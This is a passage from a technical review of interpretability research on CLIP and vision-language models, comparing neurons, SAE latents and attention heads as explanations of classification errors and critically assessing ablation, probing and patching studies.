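The label tests offer only partial support for preferring SAE latents to neurons. The two CLIP autoencoders that Bouanani and colleagues tested have 49,152 latents each and were trained on activations from the same layer and the same images. They differ in how training limits the number of active latents. One keeps only the 64 largest activations, while the other uses a penalty to discourage activity in general. With near misses and $\gamma=1$, labels for the first had an AUROC of 0.97, and labels for the second only 0.78. Labels for channels of the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.87. The networks are too different for a fair comparison between channels and latents, but a latent is clearly not easier to label just because it comes from an autoencoder.

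How understandable a unit seems also depends on how researchers display it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used their own method and two older ones to generate images for 100 latents of a transcoder trained on DINOv3, a vision model that learns without text. Four people who did not know which method had made the images rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. Images from the researchers' own method averaged 2.92, while those from the older methods averaged 1.92 and 1.95. A comparison of neurons with latents would need to use the same display method for both, because otherwise a difference in ratings might come from the method. The study included only latents, so it doesn't show whether neurons would have been rated lower.

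When tracing errors, the effect of ablating a unit matters as well as how clearly the unit can be described. A unit is useful if ablating it corrects more errors than ablating matched random units and creates few new ones. By that standard, a whole attention head could be a better choice than a neuron, even though it is much larger and often harder to describe.

### Ablating heads that respond to backgrounds

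In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) use attention heads for this purpose, in a method called Locate-Then-Correct. They leave out the MLP blocks because these have little direct effect on the embedding. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and zero-shot CLIP does worse when the bird and background don't match.

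To find the responsible heads, Yeo and colleagues use only the mismatched pictures and split them into those CLIP classified correctly and those it got wrong. For each picture, they compute how much each head directly contributes to the difference between the two class scores and note which head contributes most. They count a head as spurious if it is the top contributor clearly more often among the errors than among the correct answers. This comparison is well designed because the background conflicts with the bird in both groups, so a head cannot stand out merely by responding to mismatched backgrounds.

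Yeo and colleagues then replace the output of the spurious heads with its average over the dataset, and find no difference between this and replacing it with zero. They also strengthen the heads that help to identify the bird. They use GPT-4o to list visual differences between the classes, turn these into directions with CLIP's text encoder, and amplify those directions in the helpful heads' outputs.

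Yeo and colleagues measure success by worst-group accuracy, which is CLIP's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies least accurately. Overall accuracy could hide the effect of ablation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures show waterbirds on land, and CLIP gets 40 of them right, along with 810 of the other 900. If ablation raises the 40 to 70 and lowers the 810 to 792, overall accuracy rises only from 85.0% to 86.2%, but worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. The 18 new errors make sense because a water background helps identify most waterbirds. Yeo and colleagues also report average accuracy and the gap between it and worst-group accuracy, so readers can see when a method merely shifts errors from one group to another.

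According to the abstract, the method raises worst-group accuracy by more than 50% compared with other methods that need no training. It is unclear from the abstract whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The figure also combines the effects of removing the spurious heads and strengthening the helpful ones, so we can't tell from it how much each step contributed.

Some tests use different images from those used to find the heads. For CounterAnimal, Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds. They also used generated pictures of people at work, for which CLIP's accuracy depends on the person's gender. They chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested them on 152 others. The comparison still lacks a control that ablates random heads of similar strength.

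## Other image collections and encoder architectures

Most explanations of CLIP's errors come from ImageNet photographs and a handful of encoders. Suppose a researcher finds that a neuron in ViT-B/16 responds to water, and that ablating it corrects landbirds misclassified as waterbirds. A colleague wants to apply this result to drone photographs or another encoder. The method, the neuron label and the causal finding about the error could each transfer.

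The method transfers if the same procedure finds units that pass the same tests in the new setting, even if the units are different. The label transfers if this neuron still responds to water in the drone photographs. The causal finding transfers if ablating the neuron on those photographs also corrects more errors of this kind than ablating matched random neurons.

A neuron's label can transfer to a new image collection even if the causal finding does not, because the neuron's share of the score gap depends on the class names. If the drone classifier chooses between "harbour" and "airport", the water neuron may do more good than harm. Labels can't be carried over directly between encoders, because neuron 500 in one encoder does not correspond to neuron 500 in another. A researcher would first have to find a match, for example a neuron with similar activations on the same images, and then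 ablate it. Yeo and colleagues came close to testing a causal finding on new images when they reused the attention heads they had identified on Waterbirds for CounterAnimal.

### Labels depend on the images

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gave an early warning that interpretations of neurons may not hold across datasets. It studied BERT, a language model that turns text into general-purpose representations. Individual neurons seemed to encode a single, simple concept, judging by the sentences that activated them most, but the same neurons showed different patterns on sentences from another dataset.

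The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated. That may be too strong, because four unrelated concepts per neuron would give an average of 4 unless some datasets showed no pattern.

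According to the survey, this probably happens because sentences from the same dataset lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the top sentences come from whatever region the dataset covers. A simple classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* therefore distinguishes directions that represent a concept within one dataset from those that represent it everywhere, and recommends using several datasets.

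The same thing could easily happen with images. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on bar charts, 5 on zebras and 4 on pedestrian crossings. Its top images in a collection of animal photographs would show zebras, and in a collection of street scenes they would show crossings. A collection with plenty of all three would produce only bar charts. Each label would be correct for its own collection, and none would predict what the neuron does in the others. ("Stripes" might, but nobody would think of it after seeing only zebras.)

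For CLIP itself, the evidence is indirect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, measured how many concepts the channels of image networks seem to combine. For each channel they took the 15 ImageNet patches with the highest relevance, an estimate of how much the channel contributed to the output. GPT-4o described each patch in three words, favouring words that fitted several patches, and another model merged words with the same meaning. With $p_i$ as the frequency of word $i$ among $K$ different words, the channel's score is

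$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

If there are fewer than 15 different words, the program adds dummy words, each with a count of one, to reach 15. This makes the score hard to interpret as an absolute value. A channel whose patches all receive the same three words scores 0.70, while channels with 15 and 45 equally common words both score 1. But the score does roughly match human judgment. When Yu and colleagues showed participants 300 pairs of channels and asked which channel in each pair mixed more concepts, the score matched their answers 75% of the time.

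CLIP's ResNet-50 scored higher on average than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the 15 patches misrepresent what a channel responds to, because they come from ImageNet and CLIP learned from captioned images. This would make the difference partly an artefact of the measurement. The second is that CLIP learned about many more things than ImageNet covers, so each of its channels has to represent more concepts.

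Yu and colleagues did not test either explanation. Repeating the measurement on captioned web images, for both networks, would help distinguish between them. Even on a single image collection, the result depends on how patches are chosen. Yu and colleagues found that larger ResNets appeared more polysemantic when patches were chosen by relevance, but less so when they were chosen by activation. Anyone who claims that a CLIP neuron is polysemantic should therefore state which image collection and selection rule they used.

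### A red tint in skin photographs

Dreyer and colleagues also applied their method to distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. They used WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, and trained a new sparse autoencoder on photographs from the ISIC skin-lesion datasets. They replaced the class names with a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings of labelled photographs, so the experiment does not test zero-shot classification.

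Two of the latents that contributed most to this classifier's output, averaging 4.9% and 2.8%, responded to a red or pink tint in the background. To test whether the classifier relied on the tint, Dreyer and colleagues added red to the test images.

| | Original images | With added red |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas classified correctly | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions classified correctly | 68.1% | 82.8% |

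Red evidently counted as evidence against melanoma. The average of the two figures fell by only 3 points, from 74.3% to 71.4%, so the added colour mostly shifted answers towards "not melanoma" and made the lesions only slightly harder to tell apart. This shift matters in practice because a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm.

Changing the colour of a photograph affects many latents at once, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of any one latent. Dreyer and colleagues then targeted one of the red latents, number 2703. They compared images that strongly activated it with images that barely activated it, and estimated the direction $v$ in which the two groups' embeddings differed. They retrained the classifier while adding random amounts of $v$ to the embeddings. If the classifier has the weight vector $\beta$, adding $\epsilon v$ to an embedding changes its score by $\epsilon\,(\beta\cdot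 v)$. A classifier with a large $\beta\cdot v$ makes random mistakes on such data, so training reduces its reliance on $v$.

After retraining, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This reduction of about three quarters is good evidence that the effect depended largely on this direction. Retraining with noise along the direction of an unrelated latent would be a useful control, since any noise during training might make a classifier more stable.

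This experiment shows that the method transfers to another kind of image and another CLIP model, but it doesn't test any of the findings from ImageNet. The new autoencoder has its own latents and labels, and the task involved no ambiguous class names like "crane". Bouanani and colleagues' work on skin lesions also required new labels for new latents.

In the retrained classifier, latent 2703 counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it, although its label still held. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the latent is responding to redness in the lesion itself. Only the classifier's weights had changed, while the encoder, the autoencoder and the latent's activations stayed the same. In a zero-shot classifier, the difference between two text embeddings takes the place of those weights, so a new set of class names could reverse a unit's role in the same way. It is unclear whether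 the words "melanoma" and "benign lesion" would give the red tint a similar role, because the trained classifier may have learned the association from its labelled photographs.

### Neurons and heads in CLIP's ResNets

The method can fail on other architectures. CLIP's ResNets and Vision Transformers both add each block's output to a running total, but the ResNets then set negative values to zero, so the contributions of earlier blocks no longer add up to the final result.

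Edmund Bu and Yossi Gandelsman, in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, get around this by starting after the last of these steps. What remains is an attention layer that turns the grid of activations into the embedding. Let $x_{i,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, including a number that encodes the position, and let $a_i^h$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to that position. Apart from constants, the embedding is

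$$z=\sum_n\sum_h\Big(\sum_i a_i^h\,x_{i,n}\Big)\,w_{n,h}$$

Each pair of a neuron and a head contributes a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the image, as in the formula for second-order effects. But here the pairs account for the whole embedding, and no later layer could compensate for removing one.

Bu and Gandelsman tested how much of the embedding they could reproduce using only a few directions per unit. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with two of OpenAI's ResNets.

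| Embedding rebuilt from | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The second row follows from the formula, since multiples of a fixed vector always lie on one line, though Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. The figures for whole neurons are more informative because they show that one direction per neuron is not quite enough.

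In ViT-B/32, Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each neuron's second-order effect with a single direction and lost almost no accuracy. This seems to hold only partly for the ResNets. The comparison is a little unfair to them, though, because the neurons studied in the ResNets make up the entire embedding, whereas the approximation in ViT-B/32 left most of the embedding unchanged.

The contributions are also concentrated in relatively few pairs, since a fifth of them preserve most of the accuracy. They are much less concentrated in whole neurons, and keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38% higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. The ranking came from 1,000 ImageNet images, and the test used ImageNet too. A pair that hardly matters for ImageNet might matter a lot for satellite images, so anyone using another collection should recompute the ranking. One encoder has tens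 of thousands of pairs or more, so a fifth is still far too many to inspect by hand.

Some neuron-head pairs respond to a narrower concept than the neuron alone. Neuron 624 of RN50x16 contributes most on pictures of butterflies, while its pair with head 21 contributes most on pictures of clothing with butterflies. The automatic text labels don't capture this distinction. The strongest words for the pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative sign) and "grizzlies", and nothing in its longer list refers to clothing.

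Some pairs are polysemantic too, since the top images of this pair and others include pictures that don't fit. Bu and Gandelsman measured how similar the top ten images are for each neuron and each pair, and found far more pairs than neurons with closely matching images. But every neuron forms a pair with every head, so there are many times more pairs than neurons, and the proportion of pairs with matching images would be more informative than the number.

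An advantage of these pairs is that the direction $w_{n,h}$ is the same for every image, so a label that describes what a pair adds to the embedding cannot change with the image collection. What activates the pair can still change. Bu and Gandelsman tested this with Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs that they sorted by year to detect a dataset shift, a change in what the images show. For the words "yellow" and "convertible", they took the five pairs whose directions were closest to the word's text embedding. They then divided the length of these pairs' contributions by the length of the whole embedding and compared the result with the true share of yellow cars or convertibles.

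The two followed similar trends over the years. The average point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no property to a number, was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". This is direct evidence that labels can hold on new images, because nobody used the car photographs to choose the pairs. But it covers only two words, both for things that are easy to see in a photograph of a car.

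The study doesn't show whether CLIP makes more errors when the share of convertibles rises, or whether these pairs contribute to them. In the formula, activations and attention weights are never negative, so the bracket is never negative either if we ignore the numbers that encode position. This suggests that a pair favouring "convertible" over "sports car" does so on every image on which it is active. Removing it might stop CLIP from calling some sports cars convertibles but also make it mislabel some real convertibles. Whether this corrects more errors than it creates depends on how many cars of each type the collection contains.

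### Features from everyday images in medical questions

A set of learned features may also overfit the images it was learned from. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a question-answering system, which takes a picture and a question and generates a text answer. Its "neurons" are SAE latents, not neurons of the model, and the paper measures answer accuracy without tracing individual errors.

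The system builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba. Yan and colleagues trained an SAE on its layer-8 activations for VQAv2, a general collection of pictures and questions. A language model labelled the latents, and a program sorted them into 64 groups by label. For each question, a small trained network picks the five most relevant groups. The system then strengthens the latents in those groups in the parts of the image where those latents are most active. At a later layer, it weakens the directions that dominate the image as a whole.

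This raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, from 78.5% to 81.6%. Assigning latents to groups at random gave only 78.6%, so grouping them by meaning evidently matters on this test. On OmniMedVQA-Mini, a test that uses medical images, the system did worse than the unmodified model.

| Type of question | Unmodified model | NeuronEye | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
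| Anatomy | 48.52% | 48.10% | −0.42 |
| Diagnosis of disease | 63.74% | 60.94% | −2.80 |
| Grading of lesions | 57.61% | 55.43% | −2.18 |
| Type of imaging | 97.57% | 96.18% | −1.39 |
| Other biological attributes | 71.72% | 66.21% | −5.51 |
| All questions | 65.30% | 63.10% | −2.20 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that features learned from general images don't fully cover medical concepts. This is plausible and fits the losses on diagnosis and lesion grading, but it doesn't by itself explain why questions about anatomy, which also need specialised concepts, were hardly affected.

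The drop could also have come from the network that selects the groups or the modules that strengthen the features, since these were trained on general questions as well. In a control on CV-Bench, Yan and colleagues trained the added modules without the SAE features, and accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.5%. That loss is almost as large as the medical one and does not involve features missing from the SAE. To separate the two causes, one could train a new SAE on medical images and keep the other modules' training unchanged. A quicker check would be to compare how accurately the existing SAE reconstructs the model's activations on medical and everyday images.

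The method's effect also varied by model. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, another question-answering system, it improved answers about spatial relations by 12.1 points but made counting 8.3 points worse, whereas counting had improved slightly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yan and colleagues think the difference arises because the two models divide images into patches differently.

### When no useful direction turns up

Tracing an error to units assumes that the embedding contains information that separates the right class from the wrong one. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, describe a task where this may not hold. They asked several models, including CLIP's ViT-B/32, to rate students' engagement from 0 to 3. They used single frames from 300 webcam videos of individual students, and 1,168 pictures of whole classrooms with ratings that the researchers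 derived from visible actions such as writing, raising a hand or using a phone.

The table gives accuracy and Cohen's kappa for three ways of describing the levels to CLIP. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the version used here, large mistakes count more than small ones.

| Description of each level | Webcam: accuracy | Webcam: kappa | Classroom: accuracy | Classroom: kappa |
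|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of engagement | 37.0% | 0.04 | 14.4% | 0.10 |
| Typical behaviour | 31.3% | 0.07 | 24.7% | 0.26 |
| Mood and expression or posture | 35.0% | −0.04 | 67.3% | 0.60 |

Always giving the most common rating would be right for 35.3% of the webcam images and 54.5% of the classroom pictures. CLIP was therefore close to guessing on individual students, whatever the wording. On classrooms, it clearly beat that baseline with one of the three wordings, though the advantage is probably somewhat overstated because Goyal and colleagues picked the best wording on the same pictures. Accuracy on the classroom pictures differed by 53 points between the worst and best wordings, although every neuron in the image encoder had exactly the same activations. Those errors depended largely on the text, as with the class "tusker".

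To understand the failure on individual students, Goyal and colleagues plotted the 300 image embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. The frames clustered by student and general appearance, and each cluster contained a mixture of engagement levels. They also compared the images with the text embeddings of the four levels. All similarities lay within a range of about 0.07, and their distributions overlapped heavily whatever the true level. They report that the correct description never had the highest typical similarity, but also that, with the first wording, the description of level 2 had the highest at every true level. These statements cannot both be exact, because the description of level 2 is the correct one for level 2 images.

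If one description scores highest on nearly every image, it has a constant advantage, like the class "fig" on ImageNet. Subtracting each description's average score would remove this advantage and spread the answers over more levels. It would make the answers more accurate only if the remaining differences followed the students' engagement.

From the plot and the similarities, Goyal and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embedding space has no direction that separates the levels of engagement, but the evidence supports only a narrower claim. The similarities test only the directions that the chosen descriptions provide. The plot mainly shows the largest differences between images, and differences in faces or rooms can easily hide a small but consistent difference in one direction. As with binding errors, a trained linear classifier might find a difference that the original descriptions miss.

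Goyal and colleagues leave training such a classifier to future work. The training and test images would have to show different students, or the classifier could recognise people and remember their usual ratings. If it did better than chance on new students, researchers could look for the units that contribute along the direction it had found, and investigate why the text descriptions don't match that direction. If it did no better than chance, the information might be absent from the embedding, or even from the picture, since one frame of a ten-second video may not show whether somebody is paying attention. Ablating units close to the output could then change students' ratings, but not make them more accurate than chance.

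## Other tasks and models built on the encoder

Developers also use image encoders such as CLIP's in generative vision-language models, which write answers to questions about a picture. In these models, a language model with billions of parameters processes the encoder's output, so a wrong answer may have little to do with the encoder.

### From patches to an answer

LLaVA, a family of open generative models, combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into one vector per patch. A small trained network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens followed by the question, then writes the answer one text token at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary.

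The formula for a unit's share of the score gap relies on a fixed difference between two text embeddings, so it does not apply to a model such as LLaVA. There, dozens of layers lie between the visual tokens and the answer, and their effect depends on the question. Some units that matter for zero-shot classification cannot affect LLaVA's answer at all. LLaVA uses the patch tokens, and nothing passes from the class token to the patches after the encoder's last block, so removing one of the class-token latents that Dreyer and colleagues studied could not change the answer.

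The language model can also fail on its own. To name the color of a traffic light, it has to find the right patches, extract the color and carry it to the position where the answer begins. It may answer "green" even if the patches clearly show a red light.

### Errors despite encoded evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an encoder of its own, for the color, material or shape of one object in each of 6,074 photographs, and gave them a list of possible answers. The photographs came from a collection with labelled objects.

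The probe checks whether the visual tokens contain evidence of the right answer. At each layer of the language model, it applies the Logit Lens to the tokens that cover the object, ranking the whole vocabulary for each one. For a red light, a token's score is the proportion of other color words that rank below "red". The probe averages these scores over the object's tokens, and a logistic regression combines the averages from all layers to decide whether there is evidence for "red". A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes give a positive result. On test images, the best combination of probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

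The evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds, which were 77.5% and 61.0%. For these they added noise to the object in each picture and ran the probe again. If it finds no evidence in a share $q$ of the errors with the original pictures and in a share $r$ with the noisy ones, the lower bound is

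$$1-\frac{q}{r}$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 15.6%, and the published bound implies that $r$ is about 69%. The bound assumes that the probe detects missing evidence in original pictures at least as reliably as in noisy ones. If the probe detects at least 69% of the cases with missing evidence and flags 15.6 such cases per 100 errors, then at most 22.5 of every 100 errors involve missing evidence.

This assumption could fail. A fire engine's visual tokens may favor "red" because fire engines are usually red, even if the encoder has lost the color of this one. The noisy pictures would not reveal this, because noise hides both the fire engine and its color. But the conclusion for LLaVA has a wide margin. The evidence was present in at least half of LLaVA's errors as long as the probe recognizes at least 31% of the cases where the evidence is missing. For Qwen, the probe would have to recognize at least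 60%.

A more basic problem is that the probe does not compare the right answer with the model's wrong answer. With eleven colors, "red" can rank above nine of the other ten and still rank below "green". Its score would then be about 0.9, and the probe could easily indicate evidence for "red" even though the visual tokens are stronger evidence for "green". Such an error could start in the encoder. Comparing only the right answer with the one the model gave would make the probe's measure closer to the score gap.

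Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors without changing the encoder, by increasing the attention from the prompt's words to the patches that show the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with evidence and 12% of those without, which supports the distinction between the two groups. It also made 4.74% of previously correct answers wrong. Increasing attention to a random region of the same size would be a useful control.

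If the estimates are right, missing evidence accounts for about 16% of LLaVA's errors and 30% of Qwen's, with upper bounds of 23% and 39%. These errors may not come from the encoder, because the probe reads the visual tokens inside the language model, after the conversion. For the other errors, an explanation that covers only the encoder omits the step at which the model failed to use the evidence. Encoder neurons may still contribute by making the evidence weak or by supporting a rival answer, but showing this requires ablating them and rerunning the language model.

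The estimates cover only questions about one property of one object. Counting objects or judging how they relate may depend more on the encoder. CLIP's binding errors are a similar case within zero-shot classification, because the image embedding often contains the correct pairing even when CLIP gets it wrong.

### Yes-or-no questions in three models

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, looked for the right answer later in the model, in the state from which the language model produces its answer. The questions, from the POPE benchmark, were about whether a certain object is in the picture. Zhang applied the Logit Lens to the middle layers and counted the right answer as encoded if it ranked first in at least one of them. By this measure, the right answer was encoded in 74.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B.

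These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The middle layers contained "yes" in 95 to 100% of the cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but contained "no" in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers may therefore favor "yes" on nearly every question, whatever the picture shows. They would then appear to encode the right answer whenever it was "yes".

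Zhang sorted 200 errors per model into three groups. The sorting depends on each model's default answer, the one it tends to give regardless of the picture.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer | yes | no | no |
| Model wrongly gave its default answer | 26% | 79% | 42% |
| Model wrongly gave the other answer; right answer in the middle layers | 74% | 9% | 8% |
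| Model wrongly gave the other answer; right answer not in the middle layers | 0% | 12% | 50% |

Most of the difference between LLaVA and Qwen in this table comes from how the groups are defined. A wrong "no" with "yes" in the middle layers is in the second group for LLaVA but the first for Qwen. Counted by the answer alone, the two models are much alike, with a wrong "no" in 74% of LLaVA's errors and 79% of Qwen's. InternVL3 does differ, with a wrong "yes" in 58% of its errors. Its figures also conflict, because the table implies that at most 50% of its errors can have the right answer in the middle layers, while the figure reported elsewhere is 68.5%. Zhang notes that the proportions depend on which layers are included.

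To test whether the middle layers influence the answer, Zhang used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The receiving run had ended in an error. The donor run had ended in a correct answer to a question with the opposite right answer. Copying whole-layer states corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen, and at most one of 50 in InternVL3 for any choice of layer and position. Copying the outputs of single attention heads in Qwen corrected none in 12,600 attempts. (The layers, positions, heads and pairs that Zhang lists for these attempts multiply to 100,800, so it is unclear what the smaller number counts.)

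Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal effect on the final one, but the test could hardly have shown an effect. If the right answer is "yes" and the model outputs "no", then "no" must be both the right answer and the model's output in the donor run. Copying the donor's state pushes the model towards the "no" it already outputs, so we should expect no corrections whether or not the state controls the answer. A better test would copy the same states into runs where the model had answered "yes" and count how often the answer changes to "no".

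Head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3 was an exception. Copying its output corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. In the second sample, copying the neighboring head's output corrected none, while using a random vector of the same size for head 2 corrected seven and setting head 2's output to zero corrected five. The location clearly matters, but the difference between the copied output and the random vector could be due to chance ($p=0.056$). Neither "yes" nor "no" was among the five words that the head's output promoted most, so it does not seem to carry the answer directly.

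Zhang also added a middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 errors in the second group and none of 51 in the first. A general push towards "yes" would have the same effect, since it can only correct a wrong "no". It would also turn some correct "no" answers into errors. Zhang does not claim higher overall accuracy, and reports that applying one such correction to the whole benchmark does not improve accuracy.

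### The same hard classes, but not the same confusions

Generative models can also classify images if the prompt lists the possible classes. AnchorScore, a measure proposed in 2026, is CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on each class, used to predict which classes will be hard for these models. For 13 kinds of classroom behavior, its rank correlation with the average accuracy of six generative models was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.94. For 40 everyday actions, such as cutting vegetables, the correlation was 0.82. On medical images, it was weak and could be due to chance.

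The correlation depends on the class names as well as the images. When the researchers shuffled the class descriptions but kept the image embeddings, the average correlation for classroom behavior fell to 0.18.

Two models can have high error rates on the same class but mislabel it as different classes, so the researchers also compared confusions among eight classes of teacher behavior. For each of the 28 pairs of classes, they averaged how often a model labeled the first class as the second and the second as the first. They then correlated CLIP's 28 values with those of each generative model. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the order of the classes for one of the models.

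The six correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.49 and averaged 0.28. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but all were positive, and 28 pairs are too few to rule out moderate agreement. The generative models also saw whole photographs in this test, whereas the accuracy figures for classroom behavior came from pictures cropped to one person. One model's accuracy on "blackboard-writing" was 98% with cropped pictures and 0% with whole ones.

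The lack of clear agreement is still a reason not to apply an explanation of a particular confusion to another model. For example, CLIP and a generative model might both misclassify most pictures of students reading, CLIP as "writing" and the other model as "bowing the head". A neuron that raises "writing" relative to "reading" may explain CLIP's errors, but it cannot explain the other model's, even if that model contains a matching neuron, because its wrong answer was not "writing". A shared list of hard classes helps in deciding where to look for errors, but the search for responsible units has to start again from the second model's wrong answers.

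### Neurons that matter for several tasks

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared neurons across four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in them, writing captions and matching images with texts. They used the same images for all four, so the images could not cause differences between tasks. The neurons were in the MLP blocks of the language models in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not in the image encoders.

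Their method, HONES, begins with attention heads. It replaces each head's output with the average output of the other heads in that layer and records how much the model's performance on the task drops. The heads with the largest drops count as critical. HONES then calculates how much each neuron directly adds to the score of the right answer, $c_n$, and repeats the calculation with critical head $h$ replaced, which gives $c_n^{(h)}$. The neuron's importance is

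$$I_n=\sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;c_n-c_n^{(h)}\right)\right]$$

where $w_h$ is larger for heads that matter more and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. A neuron that adds 0.5 to the right answer normally and 0.2 without the head gets 0.3 for that head and example.

To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues suppressed the highest-ranked neurons and measured the loss in performance on images they had not used to find those neurons. They report that HONES identified critical neurons better than earlier ranking methods on all four tasks and both models. Neurons that were critical for several tasks mattered more than those critical for only one, especially when question answering was among the tasks. Critical neurons also tended to lie in different layers for different tasks.

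This last result may be partly an artifact of the formula. Replacing a head changes only what comes after it, so a neuron before all the critical heads has an importance of zero, however much it contributes. The layers where HONES finds neurons therefore depend on where the critical heads are.

Wang and colleagues also trained one scaling factor for each critical neuron and left the rest of the model unchanged, which improved performance on all four tasks. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answers, but it doesn't show that they caused the original errors, because training can use a neuron to compensate for a fault elsewhere, much as register neurons can erase a written word. The importance score is also based only on the right answer, so a neuron that raises a wrong answer just as much would rank equally high. Because the tasks share images, the experiment doesn't show whether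 the same neurons matter for other kinds of pictures, and NeuronEye's losses on medical questions are a reason not to assume they do.

### Neurons for particular cultures

Some neurons may instead matter for only one kind of question. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about food, customs and other local knowledge from 25 cultural groups, defined by country and language. They used English translations of all the questions to avoid finding neurons that respond to a language rather than a culture. They studied three models, including LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they too examined only neurons in the language model.

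They divided about 10,000 questions into two halves. On the first half, they recorded how often each neuron was active for each culture, counting only questions the model answered correctly. Their selection method, ConAct, assigns a neuron to the culture for which it is active most often and scores it by its lead over the next culture. A neuron active on 30% of tokens for Ireland, 12% for Brazil and less for all others would score 0.18 for Ireland. A neuron active on 60% of tokens for Ireland and 58% for Brazil would score only 0.02, although it is active more often.

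On the second half, Zhao and colleagues set 1% of the neurons to zero and compared the new answers with the original ones. As controls, they ablated a random 1% of neurons and, to test whether the damage was specific, neurons selected for a different culture. In one example, Qwen correctly named the festival at which people in India eat a sesame sweet. The random ablation left the answer unchanged, while ablating neurons selected for India made the model name other festivals.

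Across all the questions, ablating a culture's neurons disproportionately hurt performance on questions about that culture and had limited effects on others. Neurons chosen for another culture are a more convincing control than random neurons because they went through the same selection, whereas random neurons may be active less often or lie in less important layers. The neurons selected for each culture clustered in certain layers, often in the middle or later part of the language model, though this varied by model.

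These ablations turn correct answers into errors, so they show which neurons the model needs to answer correctly but don't explain the errors it already makes. A model might do badly on questions about Ethiopia because it learned little about Ethiopian food, in which case no neuron would be responsible. Differences in subject matter could also make a neuron look culture-sensitive. If the questions for one culture were mostly about food and those for another about buildings, a neuron for food would appear to respond to culture. Comparing cultures within a single subject would help rule this out.

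Neither HONES nor the culture study shows whether an image-encoder neuron behind a zero-shot error also matters for other tasks. LLaVA would be a good model for testing this if its training left the relevant CLIP weights unchanged. A researcher could ablate the same neuron in CLIP and LLaVA, run both on the same pictures, and count the errors corrected and introduced in each.

### Measuring overlap, in images and sound

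A common way to measure sharing is to list the most important neurons for each task and compare the lists. For two lists $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard index is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

that is, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

The index needs a comparison with chance. Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from a network with 100,000 would share about ten neurons, which gives an index of 0.005. If the real lists share 200, the index is still only 0.11, but the overlap is twenty times what chance would produce. Even this overlap may not mean much if the 200 neurons are active on nearly every input. A fairer control would use random neurons that are active as often as those in the real lists. The overlap also doesn't show that a neuron does the same thing in both tasks, since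 it could support the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other.

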